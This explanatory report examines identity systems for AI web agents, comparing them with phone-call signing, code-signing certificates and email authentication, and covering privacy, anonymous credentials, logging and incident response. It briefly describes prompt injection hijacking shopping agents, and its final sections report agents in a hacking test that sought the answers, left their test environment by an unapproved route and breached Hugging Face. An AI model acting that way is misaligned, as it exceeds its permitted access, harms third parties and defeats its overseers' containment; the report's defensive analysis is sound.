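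The signer's name can be more informative than the grade. TransNexus ranked signers by the percentage of their signed calls that were robocalls. In August 2026, the ten with the highest percentages gave an A, the top grade, to 71% of the calls they signed.

Bad signers rarely lose the ability to sign. The system's governing body, STI-GA (2026), reports that in 2025 it withdrew permission to sign from 99 companies over unpaid fees and from 99 over missing revenue data. Only seven lost it after the FCC deleted their entries from its robocall database. STI-GA told the FCC that it had never permanently removed a company on its own initiative except over fees or missing data.

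This history suggests that a site should judge an agent's signature by who made it, and shouldn't treat its validity as evidence of good conduct. The comparison is less useful for deciding who may sign, because a US phone company needs central approval, which more than 1,900 have, whereas anyone with a domain can publish a Web Bot Auth key. Bad signers can therefore enter more easily, but a site can block one without waiting for a governing body to act.

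### Stolen and fraudulently obtained software certificates

Software makers sign their programs so that Windows can tell users who made them. A maker needs a certificate from a certificate authority, which is supposed to check the maker's identity first. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.33 million malware files with signatures in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*. Windows would reject most of the signatures, such as those copied from other programs. But 228,206 files had signatures made with certificates from recognised authorities, and about 40% of those files still passed Microsoft's checks at the time of writing. The authorities had revoked only 17.56% of the 11,797 certificates involved.

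The researchers worked out how attackers had obtained 536 of these certificates. In 238 cases the attackers had stolen a private key, in 184 they had used the identity of a real company or person, and in 114 they had invented one. In more than half of these cases, therefore, an authority had issued the certificate to an impostor. The true proportion could be quite different, because the researchers relied on the reasons that authorities gave for revoking certificates, and the authorities gave usable reasons for only a few.

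Attackers can also break into the issuer. In April 2026, an attacker posing as a customer persuaded support staff at the certificate authority DigiCert to open a malicious file disguised as a screenshot, according to Cybersecurity Help's *DigiCert breach leads to theft of code signing certs*. The attacker then used codes from customers' accounts to collect certificates for requests that had already passed review. PrivacySavvy's *DigiCert Breach Leads to Theft of Code-Signing Certificates Used in Malware Campaigns* reports that DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and linked 27 to the attacker. Outsiders had reported that 11 of the 27 had been used to sign malware. According to a timeline by Borecraft, DigiCert had first concluded that the breach was contained, and it handled the outside reports as ordinary abuse until 14 April.

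Agent operators and issuers should expect both kinds of failure, and defenders can't count on prompt revocation. Agents have one advantage over software, which is that a signed web request usually expires within a day. A thief therefore has to keep using the stolen key, and is shut out once sites stop accepting it. A signed program can remain valid after its certificate expires, because a timestamp proves that the maker signed it before then. The disadvantage for agents is that a fraudulent order may reach only one shop, while antivirus companies can all examine the same malicious file.

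### Email and the move to lookalike names

Email senders could once put any address in the From line. The standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC together make this harder. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message, and the receiver finds the public key through the signer's domain. DMARC requires the domain in the From line to match one that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets the owner ask receivers to reject messages that fail.

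In 2024 Google began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail to Gmail, and it reported that unauthenticated messages fell by 65% that year. Some of that drop presumably came from honest senders who set up authentication, so the figure doesn't measure the fall in fraud. Attackers now struggle to forge the exact domain of a company that enforces DMARC, but many register a similar domain and authenticate it correctly, or send from a hijacked mailbox whose messages pass every check.

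Lookalike names have also appeared in the other two systems. The Industry Traceback Group (2025), which coordinates the tracing of suspicious calls, reported that people posing as phone companies registered domains resembling theirs. Zhao and colleagues describe certificate applicants who replace letters with similar ones, such as the l in "Apple" with a capital I.

If most agents sign their requests, attackers will probably move from forging Larkfield's exact domain to registering a lookalike such as larkfie1d.example. Till compares domains with its list character by character, so the lookalike can't match Larkfield's existing entry. It could still fool the employee who adds new operators to the list.

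### Public logs for web certificates

Website certificates have a good defence against careless issuers, called certificate transparency. It works as follows.

1. A certificate authority sends each new certificate to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to include it.
3. The website presents these promises along with its certificate, and major browsers reject a certificate without them.
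4. The domain's owner watches the logs for certificates that it didn't request.

Each log also publishes a hash that covers all its entries. If the log's operator removed an entry, the hash would no longer match the one others had already seen. In 2015, Google used these logs to discover that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission.

The logs expose a bad certificate only after an authority has issued it, and only if somebody checks them. They don't reveal a stolen key, because the theft creates no new certificate. A certificate for a lookalike domain does appear, but the authority issued it correctly to the domain's owner. Software signing has no comparable public record, so Zhao and colleagues had to extract the certificates from malware they had collected.

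Agent identity gets part of this protection from the web. Sites fetch Larkfield's key directory over HTTPS, so if an attacker tricked an authority into issuing a certificate for Larkfield's domain, the certificate would appear in the logs. But neither Web Bot Auth nor A2A requires a public log of agents' own keys. If someone broke into Larkfield's web server and added a key to the directory, Larkfield would not learn of it from a log. Systems that keep DID documents on a blockchain offer more of this protection, because anyone can see when an agent's keys change.

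A similar log of certificates for whole products would let Larkfield search for credentials falsely issued in its name. Logging a credential for every instance would be harder to justify, because competitors could count Larkfield's customers from the log.

### Does intent matter more than identity?

All five bad orders would pass an identity check, and defenders would usually have to rely on what the agent does. Reyzelman makes the same point by comparing identity checks to knowing who is at the door. TinyFish, which sells web agents, adds that one key can represent either a company's own crawler or a service that carries out tasks for thousands of unrelated people, and a site can't tell which from the signature.

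Prompt injection makes this argument especially persuasive, and older systems offer little guidance on it. The nearest equivalent in telephony is a hacked customer account. Phone companies blamed hacked accounts in about 7% of completed traces in 2024, although this is also a convenient excuse. A customer whose password was stolen can change it, but replacing Pantry's key after an injection would not help, because the attacker never had the key. A 2026 conference talk, as summarised by the login software company Corbado, described the threat to ordinary software as a stolen credential and the threat to an agent as someone influencing what it reads.

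Defenders can learn from behaviour only if they can connect one action with the next. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* that Cerf, one of the internet's designers, has joined a project to give agents a durable identity. STIR/SHAKEN's designers similarly expected signers to build a reputation from the calls they signed, so that receiving companies could treat calls differently based on that reputation.

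A stable identifier can help a shop recognize hostile orders by linking failed payments. In an invented example, card payments fail on 5% of honest orders and 60% of hostile ones, and 1 in 50 orders is hostile. After one failed payment, the chance that the order is hostile rises from 2% to about 20%, which hardly justifies blocking a customer. If two orders under the same identifier fail with different cards, the chance is about 75%, and after three it is 97%. Without the identifier, the shop couldn't link the three failures, and the chance would be about 20% for each order.

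This calculation assumes that the identifier belongs to one sender. If all 10,000 of Larkfield's customers share it, three failed payments are unremarkable, as TinyFish's argument implies. Instance numbers would separate the customers if Larkfield assigns the numbers honestly. A dishonest operator could invent a new number for every order, so the shop should also keep a record for the operator.

Phone tracing provides some evidence that identity is valuable. Traces in 2024 passed through an average of 4.9 companies. A signature names the company that signed, so investigators can skip ahead to that company. In 55% of traces, it was where the call began. STI-GA writes that signatures make tracing faster but doesn't measure the time saved. Signatures can also mislead investigators, since in some 2025 traces the signing company wasn't on the call's path.

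### When a bad identity is cheap to replace

A bad record deters an attacker only if a new identity is expensive or hard to get. Traces in 2025 turned up an average of 30 or more new phone companies a month. Some may have been old offenders under new names, but the count doesn't show how many. Many newcomers had an innocent reason to appear, because a rule change required companies to sign with their own certificates, and more than 550 joined the signing system that year.

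The evidence from software is clearer. Zhao and colleagues found that 3,484 of 12,989 holders of abused certificates had more than one, sometimes under slightly altered names. In 315 cases, malware used this tactic to get around revocation.

The price of a new identity varies widely. Registering one through AgentDID would cost $0.88. The smallest US phone companies pay $450 a year to take part in the signing system and must also register with the FCC. Intrinsec's *The EV Signature Market* (2024) found criminals selling software certificates of the type with the strictest identity checks for $2,000 to $6,000. The sellers get them by registering a new company or impersonating an existing one.

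Suppose an attacker earns $50 from each fraudulent order, and the shop blocks the identity after 20 orders. Each identity brings in $1,000, so the attacker profits if it cost $0.88 or $450 but loses money if it cost $2,000. If the shop blocked it after eight orders, the $450 identity would lose money too. A shop can make up for cheap identities by detecting fraud sooner or by limiting what newcomers can buy. But the attacker could use the same identity at 50 shops, and Web Bot Auth gives those shops no way to warn one another.

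A 2025 glossary submitted to the IETF mentions one-time payments and subscriptions as possible conditions for registering an agent. Such charges would make a discarded identity more expensive to replace, but also make an established one more attractive to steal. In Zhao and colleagues' data, malware signed with stolen keys went undetected for an average of 66 days, compared with 39 days for malware signed under invented identities and 25 for malware signed under impersonated ones. In 78% of the thefts, the certificate was also still used to sign harmless software. If a thief used Pantry's key, Till would likewise receive the fraudulent orders mixed in with Larkfield's honest ones.

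## What does verified identity cost users and small operators?

A shop can deter repeat offenders by making new identities expensive, but honest people then pay the same price. If proving a company's identity cost $2,000, Larkfield could spread that over 10,000 customers at 20 cents each, while someone who runs a single agent at home would pay the full amount. Durable identifiers also let a shop keep track of honest users like Ines as well as fraudsters.

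### What an identifier reveals about its user

Suppose that in one week instance 4471 buys a blood sugar monitor from a pharmacy, asks a letting agency about cheaper flats and books a train to a job interview. Each business learns one fact about its customer. If all three log the identifier pantry:4471 and sell their logs to a data broker, the broker can combine them. If one of the logs includes Ines's name, the broker can link all three records to her.

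Flanagan raises this objection and adds that an agent's requests can reveal what a person is trying to achieve. A history of visits to airline websites reveals much less than a request for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and arrives in time for an interview the person's employer mustn't hear about. Flanagan accepts that data brokers already track people's browsing, but expects agents to make far more information available if someone can link the agents' activities.

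Pantry could reduce the linking by identifying itself differently at each site. Larkfield could keep a secret number *k* for Ines and compute

identifier at a site = H(*k*, the site's domain name)

The pharmacy would see the same value each time 4471 returned, and the letting agency would see an unrelated one. Instance 4471 would also need a separate key pair for each site, because a public key that it used everywhere would identify it just as well. If each of the 10,000 customers visited 20 sites, Larkfield would have to issue 200,000 credentials instead of 10,000. Larkfield could still link every visit, and so could businesses that received the same email address, card number or delivery address.

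Some transactions don't require a name. Flanagan points out that a service can confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. For example, Ines's bank could leave her name out of a signed statement that the agent may spend $200.

### Who might be locked out

Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced the company's list of "signed agents", which mostly take directions from end users, run on a platform that signs its requests, and comply with Cloudflare's policy. The website Agent Community objects that operators have to apply and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes inactive entries. An agent that someone runs at home to buy groceries once a week could sign every request correctly and still have too little traffic to qualify.

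Other critics object to one company running the list. In *Cloudflare's Signed Agents System Criticized as Internet Gatekeeping*, positiveblue calls the list a vendor's approval system rather than an internet protocol. Ingram's *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?* also questions Cloudflare's plan to decide which agents are trusted.

In Cloudflare's defence, any site can check signatures without using its list. Agent Community also concedes that the list is useful to Cloudflare's customers from the first day. But a home user gains little from signing if the sites they visit ignore signatures from unlisted agents. Browserbase, which has worked with Cloudflare on agent identity, compares a signed identity to a passport and says its usefulness depends on how many partners accept it. The critics infer the harm from the programme's rules and don't count the agents it has shut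 out, so nobody can tell from their arguments how common the problem is.

Sites may suspect an unrecognised agent even if it has done nothing wrong. IETF's *reCAPTCHA and Agents*, a slide deck about a widely used test for bots, says that abuse and automation are so closely associated that agents are "guilty by association", and concludes that agents will need special treatment to succeed. It also argues that sites want customers who use agents, which gives sites a commercial reason to find a way to admit agents.

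Payment companies could become gatekeepers too. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* describes schemes from Visa and Mastercard in which shopping agents register with a payment network and sign their requests, so merchants can recognise approved agents. If most shops required this, a home user would need a card company's approval as well as a working key.

According to Fortune (2026), Cloudflare has since offered any user an identity in the form of a permanent web address that agents can present to merchants, along with a wallet for payments. *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) describes the identity as optional, and Fortune reports that users can remain pseudonymous. This helps people who don't want to run a domain, but they still depend on Cloudflare. If a user's agents present the same pseudonym everywhere, their activity can still be linked.

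### Records that outlive their purpose

The records that help police trace a phone scam could also help a government find everyone whose agent contacted an opposition party. An intermediary that withholds Ines's name until a court asks for it protects her only if the courts are independent and its records are secure.

Safety certificates could create an even more sensitive store of data. An issuer that wanted to certify Ines's own copy of Pantry would have to inspect what she had told it. Northgate avoids this by testing Pantry as a product. A government could also require strict identification only for agents run by companies and public bodies, and require much less for personal ones. But a fraudster would then describe a business agent as personal.

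PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* quotes a warning from Cloudflare that once the infrastructure for proving one thing exists, sites may start to demand proof of others. For example, a site that now requires proof that an agent belongs to an approved group might later require proof of the age or country of the agent's user.

*Moving past bots vs. humans* (sysdesign-wiki, 2026) summarises Cloudflare's trilemma, in which a system can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two at once. The web is mostly decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can return under a new identity. Requiring people to log in makes them accountable but removes their anonymity. Keeping both anonymity and accountability requires someone to set and enforce rules.

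### Blocking one user of a shared agent

Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) lists 14 problems that agents create for websites, according to Rijo (2026) in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. They range from disputed purchases to articles that agents read without anyone seeing an advertisement. The paper's main principle is that users and sites should keep the same business relationship and security responsibilities when an agent comes between them. It sets out a four-level scale of user identity and announces a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take the work to standards bodies, but doesn't name the coalition's members.

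The paper deals mainly with agents that run in an operator's cloud, such as Meta's Muse. Their requests reach a site from the operator's computers, so the site can't easily tell one customer from another. In an earlier post, Cloudflare admitted that blocking everything from the same source, its usual response to an attack, could shut out honest users of an agent platform "who just want to order pizza".

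Cloudflare's Hashed User ID lets a site act against a single account. Cloudflare creates this identifier from the main credential a person gives the site, such as a username, according to its *Account Abuse Protection* documentation.

1. Pantry signs in to Ines's account at the shop.
2. Cloudflare, which handles the shop's traffic, turns her username into a string of characters that is unique to her and to that shop.
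3. The shop looks up the string and sees the account's logins and sign-ups, IP addresses, locations, devices and browsers.
4. If the activity looks abusive, the shop creates a rule to log, challenge or block that user.

The shop already knew Ines's username, so it doesn't learn who she is from the string. It gains a convenient record of her activity that security staff can study without seeing her name. But the method depends on a login, so a news site that lets everyone read without an account couldn't use it to tell readers apart.

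Two sites can't link Ines's visits by matching her strings, because Cloudflare produces a different string for each site. They could still compare usernames, which are often email addresses. Cloudflare could technically link her logins because it processes them for both sites, although it presents the feature as a way to protect privacy. Larkfield can link her visits without the strings, because its own agent makes them.

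Larkfield can't simply assign a false Hashed User ID, because the value comes from the login at the shop. However, if Larkfield stores Ines's password so that Pantry can sign in, a dishonest employee could misuse her account, and the activity would be recorded under her ID. If the shop counts failed logins towards a user's record, an outsider without the password could also get Ines blocked by entering her username with hundreds of wrong passwords. An abuser can also open another account and get a new ID.

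If operators assigned the user identifiers, the system would be easier to cheat. As with instance numbers, Larkfield could give a fraudster a new identifier after every block. The shop would have reason to restrict Larkfield as a whole if it had blocked 50 users and the fraud under Larkfield's signature hadn't fallen. Larkfield could also file the fraudster's orders under Ines's identifier. Detecting that would require evidence from Ines, such as her own record of what she ordered.

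Small websites may have to wait for these controls. Cloudflare's documentation lists the feature as early access for enterprise customers of its bot management service.

### Proving membership without giving a name

Rescorla worried in an IETF meeting that bot authentication might end anonymous browsing, and has since helped design an alternative. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose that a bot prove it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. They warn that the current draft, published in July 2026, hasn't yet had significant security analysis.

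An organisation called an anchor decides who joins the group. It might require proof that the operator is a registered company, or charge $100. The rest of the process relies on a zero-knowledge proof, a tool that can also verify a model's answer without revealing its weights.

1. Larkfield registers Pantry with an anchor. The anchor checks that Pantry meets its policy and signs an endorsement.
2. On its first visit to the shop, Pantry proves that it has a valid endorsement from that anchor. The shop doesn't see the endorsement itself.
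3. The shop, or a company working for it, gives Pantry an anonymous credential that is good for a limited number of requests.
4. Pantry uses this credential on later requests. The shop can tell that an approved bot sent each one but can't link them to Pantry or to one another.

The design uses two stages because the general proof in step 2 takes a lot of computing. Pantry produces that proof once and then relies on the credential, which takes less computing.

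Pantry could defeat the limit by repeating step 2 whenever it ran out of requests. To prevent this, each proof includes a value called a nullifier, which is tied to the endorsement, the shop's domain and the current time window. In simplified form,

nullifier = F(secret in the endorsement, shop's domain, time window)

If Pantry asks the same shop for a second credential in the same window, its new proof looks different but has the same nullifier, so the shop refuses. At another shop or in the next window, Pantry's nullifier is different. Rescorla and Barnes note that the specification they build on appears to omit the shop's identity when calculating the nullifier. If so, a bot might be unable to use one endorsement at many sites until the specification's designers fix it.

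The shop has to give every bot from the same anchor the same limit, because it can't tell them apart. If Larkfield has one endorsement for all of Pantry, its 10,000 customers share one allowance. An anchor for high-traffic bots could justify a larger allowance, or Larkfield could get an endorsement for each instance.

### What anonymous proof costs the defender

The limits work better when joining costs more. The credential stuffing operation of October 2026 made 414,210 visits in a week, or about 59,000 a day. If the marketplace had required anonymous credentials and allowed each bot 1,000 requests a day, the attackers would have needed 60 endorsements. At $100 each, those would have cost $6,000. If the anchor had been free, the limit would have done little to stop them.

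Bots can also pool their allowances. If one bot needs only shop A and another needs only shop B, each can use both bots' endorsements at the shop it needs and get twice the intended limit there.

A site gives up the ability to judge a bot by its record. It can't put a particular bot on an allow list or a deny list, or audit what that bot did last week. Rescorla and Barnes say that patterns such as credential stuffing also become harder to detect. For example, a shop can't link several failed card payments to one bot, so each remains weak evidence of fraud. The shop can still use IP addresses and other signals, but the credential adds nothing to them.

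Anonymity also makes it harder to find the culprit. An investigator could ask the anchor for its list of members, but the anchor can't tell which member sent the request. The shop could stop accepting the anchor, but that would also turn away all its honest members.

A bot's anonymity depends on how many others share its group. Suppose an anchor has endorsed 10,000 bots. If sites could ask ten independent yes-or-no questions about each bot, and half the bots answered yes to each, the answers would divide them into 1,024 groups of about ten. A site that noticed an unusual IP address could probably single out the bot using it. A dishonest anchor could identify bots more directly by signing each endorsement with a different key. Rescorla and Barnes suggest that public checks on the anchor's keys might expose this.

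The exclusion objection applies here too, because an anchor decides who may join. Operators would find it easiest if a few anchors were enough for most sites, but those anchors would have great power over who can use the web. A company that handles traffic for many sites could run its own anchor, and its refusal might keep a bot out of all those sites. Rescorla and Barnes compare anchors to the certificate authorities that already serve millions of websites. But those authorities mostly check who controls a domain, a much narrower question than whether a bot deserves access.

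PACT (Private Access Control Tokens) applies similar ideas to people's browsers. SecurityBrief US describes it as a way to separate legitimate people and authorised agents from abusive traffic without forced logins or tracking cookies. A site that knows a user would issue an anonymous token, which the browser could show elsewhere. Collins (2026), in *Keeping the internet authentic*, reports that the browsers behind the project have about 77% of the market, so the system could spread quickly, but people whose browsers don't support it might meet more obstacles.

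### Whether the law requires agents to identify themselves

Some laws require automated systems to disclose themselves to people. California passed a law in 2018 against using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Both laws protect the people who deal with these systems, but neither sets out a general duty for a shopping agent to identify itself to a shop's server.

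Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over an AI agent that didn't identify itself, under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, which prohibit unauthorised computer access. The agent is an assistant in Perplexity's browser, Comet, that can sign in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. The law firm Ropes & Gray recounts in *Tool or Intruder* (2026) that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it wouldn't authorise such products. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

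On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that Amazon was likely to win because it hadn't authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not its customers had.

A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the panel as saying that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The panel reasoned that Amazon's customers were accessing its servers through their own computers, so Perplexity probably wasn't accessing them at all. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, defended this as legally and technically correct. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to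 shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that the panel reached the same conclusion about the California law and sent the case back to the lower court.

Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so Perplexity can keep shopping on Amazon for its users while the lawsuit continues.

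Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar this kind of traffic. The ruling was preliminary and covered only two statutes, so it doesn't support a conclusion that broad. The panel lifted an order against Perplexity but didn't order Amazon to serve the assistant, so the decision doesn't prevent Amazon from trying to detect and block it. The panel also relied on Comet running on the customer's own computer. A court might decide differently about an agent that runs in its operator's cloud, because the operator's machines would then contact the site.

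### Three tasks and three kinds of proof

A named proof connects an agent to a person or company that the law recognises. A pseudonymous proof gives a stable identifier without a name, and an anonymous proof shows only membership of a group. The best choice depends on the task.

| Task | Named | Pseudonymous | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a page | The site can connect what Ines reads with her name | The site can build a profile of a returning reader | The site can limit the number of requests without building a profile |
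| Making a payment | The shop knows whom to contact in a dispute | The shop can recognise a customer whose name only the payment company knows | The shop can accept final payment in advance but can't use the customer's record |
| Tracing an attack | The investigator gets a name, which may be stolen or false | The investigator can link the attacker's actions, and may get a name from whoever holds it | The investigator gets only the anchor and its members |

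For a public page, an anonymous proof is usually enough. Cloudflare argues that sites should worry less about whether a visitor is a bot and more about, for example, whether it is attacking them or how much load a crawler creates. A site can control the load by limiting requests, without recording what anyone read. Neither a request limit nor a name proves how an operator will use an article.

Payments would often work well if the shop knew the customer by a pseudonym and the bank knew her name. Till could recognise a returning customer and notice repeated failed payments, while the bank handled disputes. Ines would still have to give Till an address to deliver the saucepans to, so a pseudonym would protect her more when she buys a download.

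Tracing is the hardest task to reconcile with privacy, because a site has to choose what proof to require before it knows whether a visitor is an attacker, and it can't recover a name from an anonymous credential afterwards. A shop could accept anonymous agents on its product pages, require a pseudonym for signing in, and ask for stronger proof before a large order. The scanners that searched public sites for exposed passwords would never have reached the stricter checks, so the shop would have to keep files containing passwords off its public pages whatever identity system it used.

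## How should defenders use identity data during an attack and after it?

A shop that demands stronger proof for riskier actions will still receive many requests from senders it can't identify. It has to decide immediately what to allow for each request. If an attack follows, its staff will also need to know what the shop had verified at the time.

### What to record for each request

An ordinary web log records the name a visitor gave and the address it came from, but not whether anyone checked them, so an investigator can't use it to tell Pantry from a bot that used Pantry's name. For an order from Pantry, the shop could log the following.

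| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Stated identifier | pantry:4471, operated by Larkfield |
| Verified identifier | The address of Larkfield's key directory. The shop didn't check the instance number |
| Key | Larkfield's public key and its hash |
| Method of the check | A signature over the site's name, the method and the path, with a nonce |
| Times | Request at 14:05, key directory fetched at 11:59 |
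| Grade of each claim | Purpose: Larkfield's word. Spending limit: signed by Ines. Safety test: signed by Northgate, with a revocation list from 13:00 |
| Action and result | Order for $150, accepted |

The shop should keep the key itself because Larkfield may replace it. If Larkfield has done so, an investigator who repeats the check a month later with its current keys will find that it fails, and might mistake a genuine request for a forgery. The shop should also keep the signature and the text it covered, so that an outsider can repeat the check. It should record when it fetched the directory, to show whether it relied on an old copy that still listed a stolen key.

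The grade shows who, if anyone, vouches for a claim. The shop can give its highest grade to facts it observed itself, such as a payment that cleared.

The result of the identity check needs four possible values:

- Absent: the request doesn't name an agent.
- Unverified: the request names an agent, but the shop didn't or couldn't check the name.
- Failed: the shop completed the check and the evidence didn't match.
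- Verified: the shop completed the check and the evidence matched.

If the shop can't fetch Larkfield's keys during an outage and records Pantry's orders as "failed" instead of "unverified", the log will look as if there were many forgeries. Even when a check does run and fails, the cause may be innocent, such as a wrong clock.

### What each result may justify

The shop could use the results as follows.

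| Result | Public pages | Signing in | Payments and account changes | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Ordinary rate limit | Ordinary login checks | Small amounts, with the customer's confirmation above a cap | No one to ask yet |
| Unverified | The same limit. The name may be used for rough statistics | As for absent | As for absent | Ask the named operator, as a possible victim |
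| Failed | A lower limit if failures continue | An extra check | Refuse the agent's order and let the customer place it | As for unverified |
| Operator verified | A higher limit if the operator has a good record | Ordinary checks, plus a limit for the operator | As for absent, because the customer's permission is still unproven | Ask the operator to explain the request |
| Operator, instance and customer's permission verified | As for a verified operator | The same, plus a limit for the instance | Up to the customer's limit or the shop's cap, whichever is lower | Ask the operator about that instance |

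A visitor with an unverified name never gets better treatment than one with no name, because anyone can type a name. An attacker whose signatures fail can stop sending them and move from the third row to the first or second. Treating failed signatures more strictly therefore catches only careless attackers, and the shop shouldn't let it seriously burden honest operators with technical faults.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a similar tiered system that workshop participants designed in August 2026. A third-party registry would link each agent to a legally responsible person and give it a pseudonym. Depending on the risk, a business could ignore the agent's identity, confirm only that the agent is registered, or ask the registry for details such as the agent's permissions. Hadfield and colleagues suggest requiring more information before an agent opens a bank account, rents AI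 chips or synthesises biological materials.

### Why limits on the action matter

A hijacked Pantry would end up in the bottom row of the table, while an agent working inside Ines's own browser might stay in the top row. In both cases the shop still has its own limits on the action, such as caps and fresh confirmations. Loosemore also recommends giving the customer a receipt and a way to undo the result. He adds that a valid login session is evidence that someone controls the account, but doesn't prove that a human performed the action.

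Suppose that the identity checks let an attacker through with probability *q*, and that the attacker can then take at most *L*. The average loss per attempt is at most

*q* × *L*

Better identity checks reduce *q*, the chance that an attacker gets through, and limits on the action reduce *L*, the loss if one does. If an attacker has hijacked a genuine agent, *q* may be close to 1, but lowering the cap on orders to a new address from $900 to $100 would still reduce the greatest possible loss by eight-ninths. The shop would have to stop eight of every nine attackers to achieve the same reduction through identity checks.

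The cap must cover everything on the customer's account over a period, such as a day. Otherwise the attacker could split the $900 among nine orders or nine agents.

Asking the user to confirm an action helps only if the agent can't give the confirmation itself. If Pantry can read Ines's email and the shop sends the confirmation link there, a hijacked Pantry can approve its own order. The shop could instead send the request to an app on her phone that Pantry can't access.

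Most visits don't need such checks. Pogorelec reports that agents only read pages or compared products in 85% of the 281,627 visits in a Cequence sample from October 2026. In about one in seven visits, they went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account. Cequence advises sites to save extra checks for payments, new payees and changes to who controls an account.

### An attack in Pantry's name

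At 14:00 one Tuesday, the shop's login page starts receiving 300 requests a minute claiming to come from Pantry, and nearly all the passwords are wrong. By 14:20 the page has received 6,000 of these requests.

The responder should first slow down or challenge sign-ins that show this pattern, whatever name they carry. Blocking the name "Pantry" would cut off Ines and thousands of other customers, and the attacker could pick another name within a minute. The responder also shouldn't wait for an automated bot score to confirm the attack. Cequence analysed behaviour to block an attack on a consumer brand in which about 82% of the traffic scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection.

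Once the login page is safe, the responder can use the identity records to look for the source.

| What the records show | Likely explanation | Whom to notify first | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No valid signatures, although Larkfield signs everything | Forgery | Larkfield, as the victim, and the network that the requests came from | Keep accepting Pantry's signed requests |
| The same few valid signatures on many requests | Copied signatures | Larkfield, and whoever runs the system that leaked them | Reject repeated nonces, and require signatures that cover more of the request |
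| New valid signatures that Larkfield has no record of making | A stolen key | Larkfield, urgently | Stop accepting the key and fetch the directory again |
| New valid signatures that match Larkfield's records | A genuine agent, which someone may have hijacked | Larkfield, and through it the affected customers | Block the instances involved |

In every case, the shop must also warn customers whose passwords worked.

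The responder needs Larkfield's help to tell the last two rows apart. The shop can send Larkfield the time and signature of each request, without usernames or passwords, and ask which requests appear in its records. A match doesn't rule out a break-in, because a thief who controls Larkfield's server could make it sign the requests and record them as usual.

If the requests came from genuine instances, Larkfield can look at what those instances read beforehand. Suppose 40 instances with different customers all opened the same product review and then went to the shop's login page. The review probably contained a prompt injection, and Larkfield should warn the site that published it. If only one instance was involved and its customer had typed the instructions, the customer is the more likely culprit.

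Several mistakes could wrongly implicate Larkfield:

- The responder searches the log for "Larkfield" and overlooks the column that shows the checks failed.
- The requests came from the cloud service that Larkfield uses, and the responder forgets that other customers rent servers there too.
- The signatures belong to a lookalike domain.
- The shop's software looked up the key by its hash alone and credited an attacker's key to Larkfield.

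The responder also shouldn't use contact details from an unverified ID. If the attacker wrote the ID, the shop's warning would go to the attacker, and Larkfield would look suspicious for not replying. The shop should use an address it already had on file or one from Larkfield's verified domain.

Until the responder has ruled out the other explanations, any public notice should refer to "requests that used Pantry's name". Calling them "an attack by Pantry" would accuse Larkfield of something the shop hasn't established.

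### How investigators traced the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents acted autonomously, but the company didn't know which model they used. Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement and didn't publicly name a suspect.

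Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They had been taking an internal test of hacking ability and had gone looking for the answers. OpenAI had not intended them to leave the test environment.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the breach |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
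| 19 | A security alert led OpenAI to unexpected behaviour by its own agents, with no sign yet of a connection |
| 20 | The two companies compared evidence and found the connection |
| 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role |

In its later technical report, OpenAI explains how the companies made the connection. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two because of the breach. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

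The matching credentials alone were not conclusive, since two intruders might have obtained them separately. An attacker can also plant a false server name, like the forged header in Olympic Destroyer. The conclusion is much stronger because OpenAI could compare the evidence with records of its agents' actions, and because it accepted responsibility against its own interest.

The companies found the source nine days after the first compromise and four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Working out what the intruder had done took less time. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of days, but the analysis didn't identify the operator.

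### Would an agent ID have helped?

An optional ID would probably not have helped Hugging Face. The agents used the credentials of Hugging Face's users and worked through a machine belonging to another company's customer. A defender who trusted the account names or the network address would have started by investigating innocent people. OpenAI could have attached an ID to all traffic that left its test environment by the approved route, but the agents found another way out.

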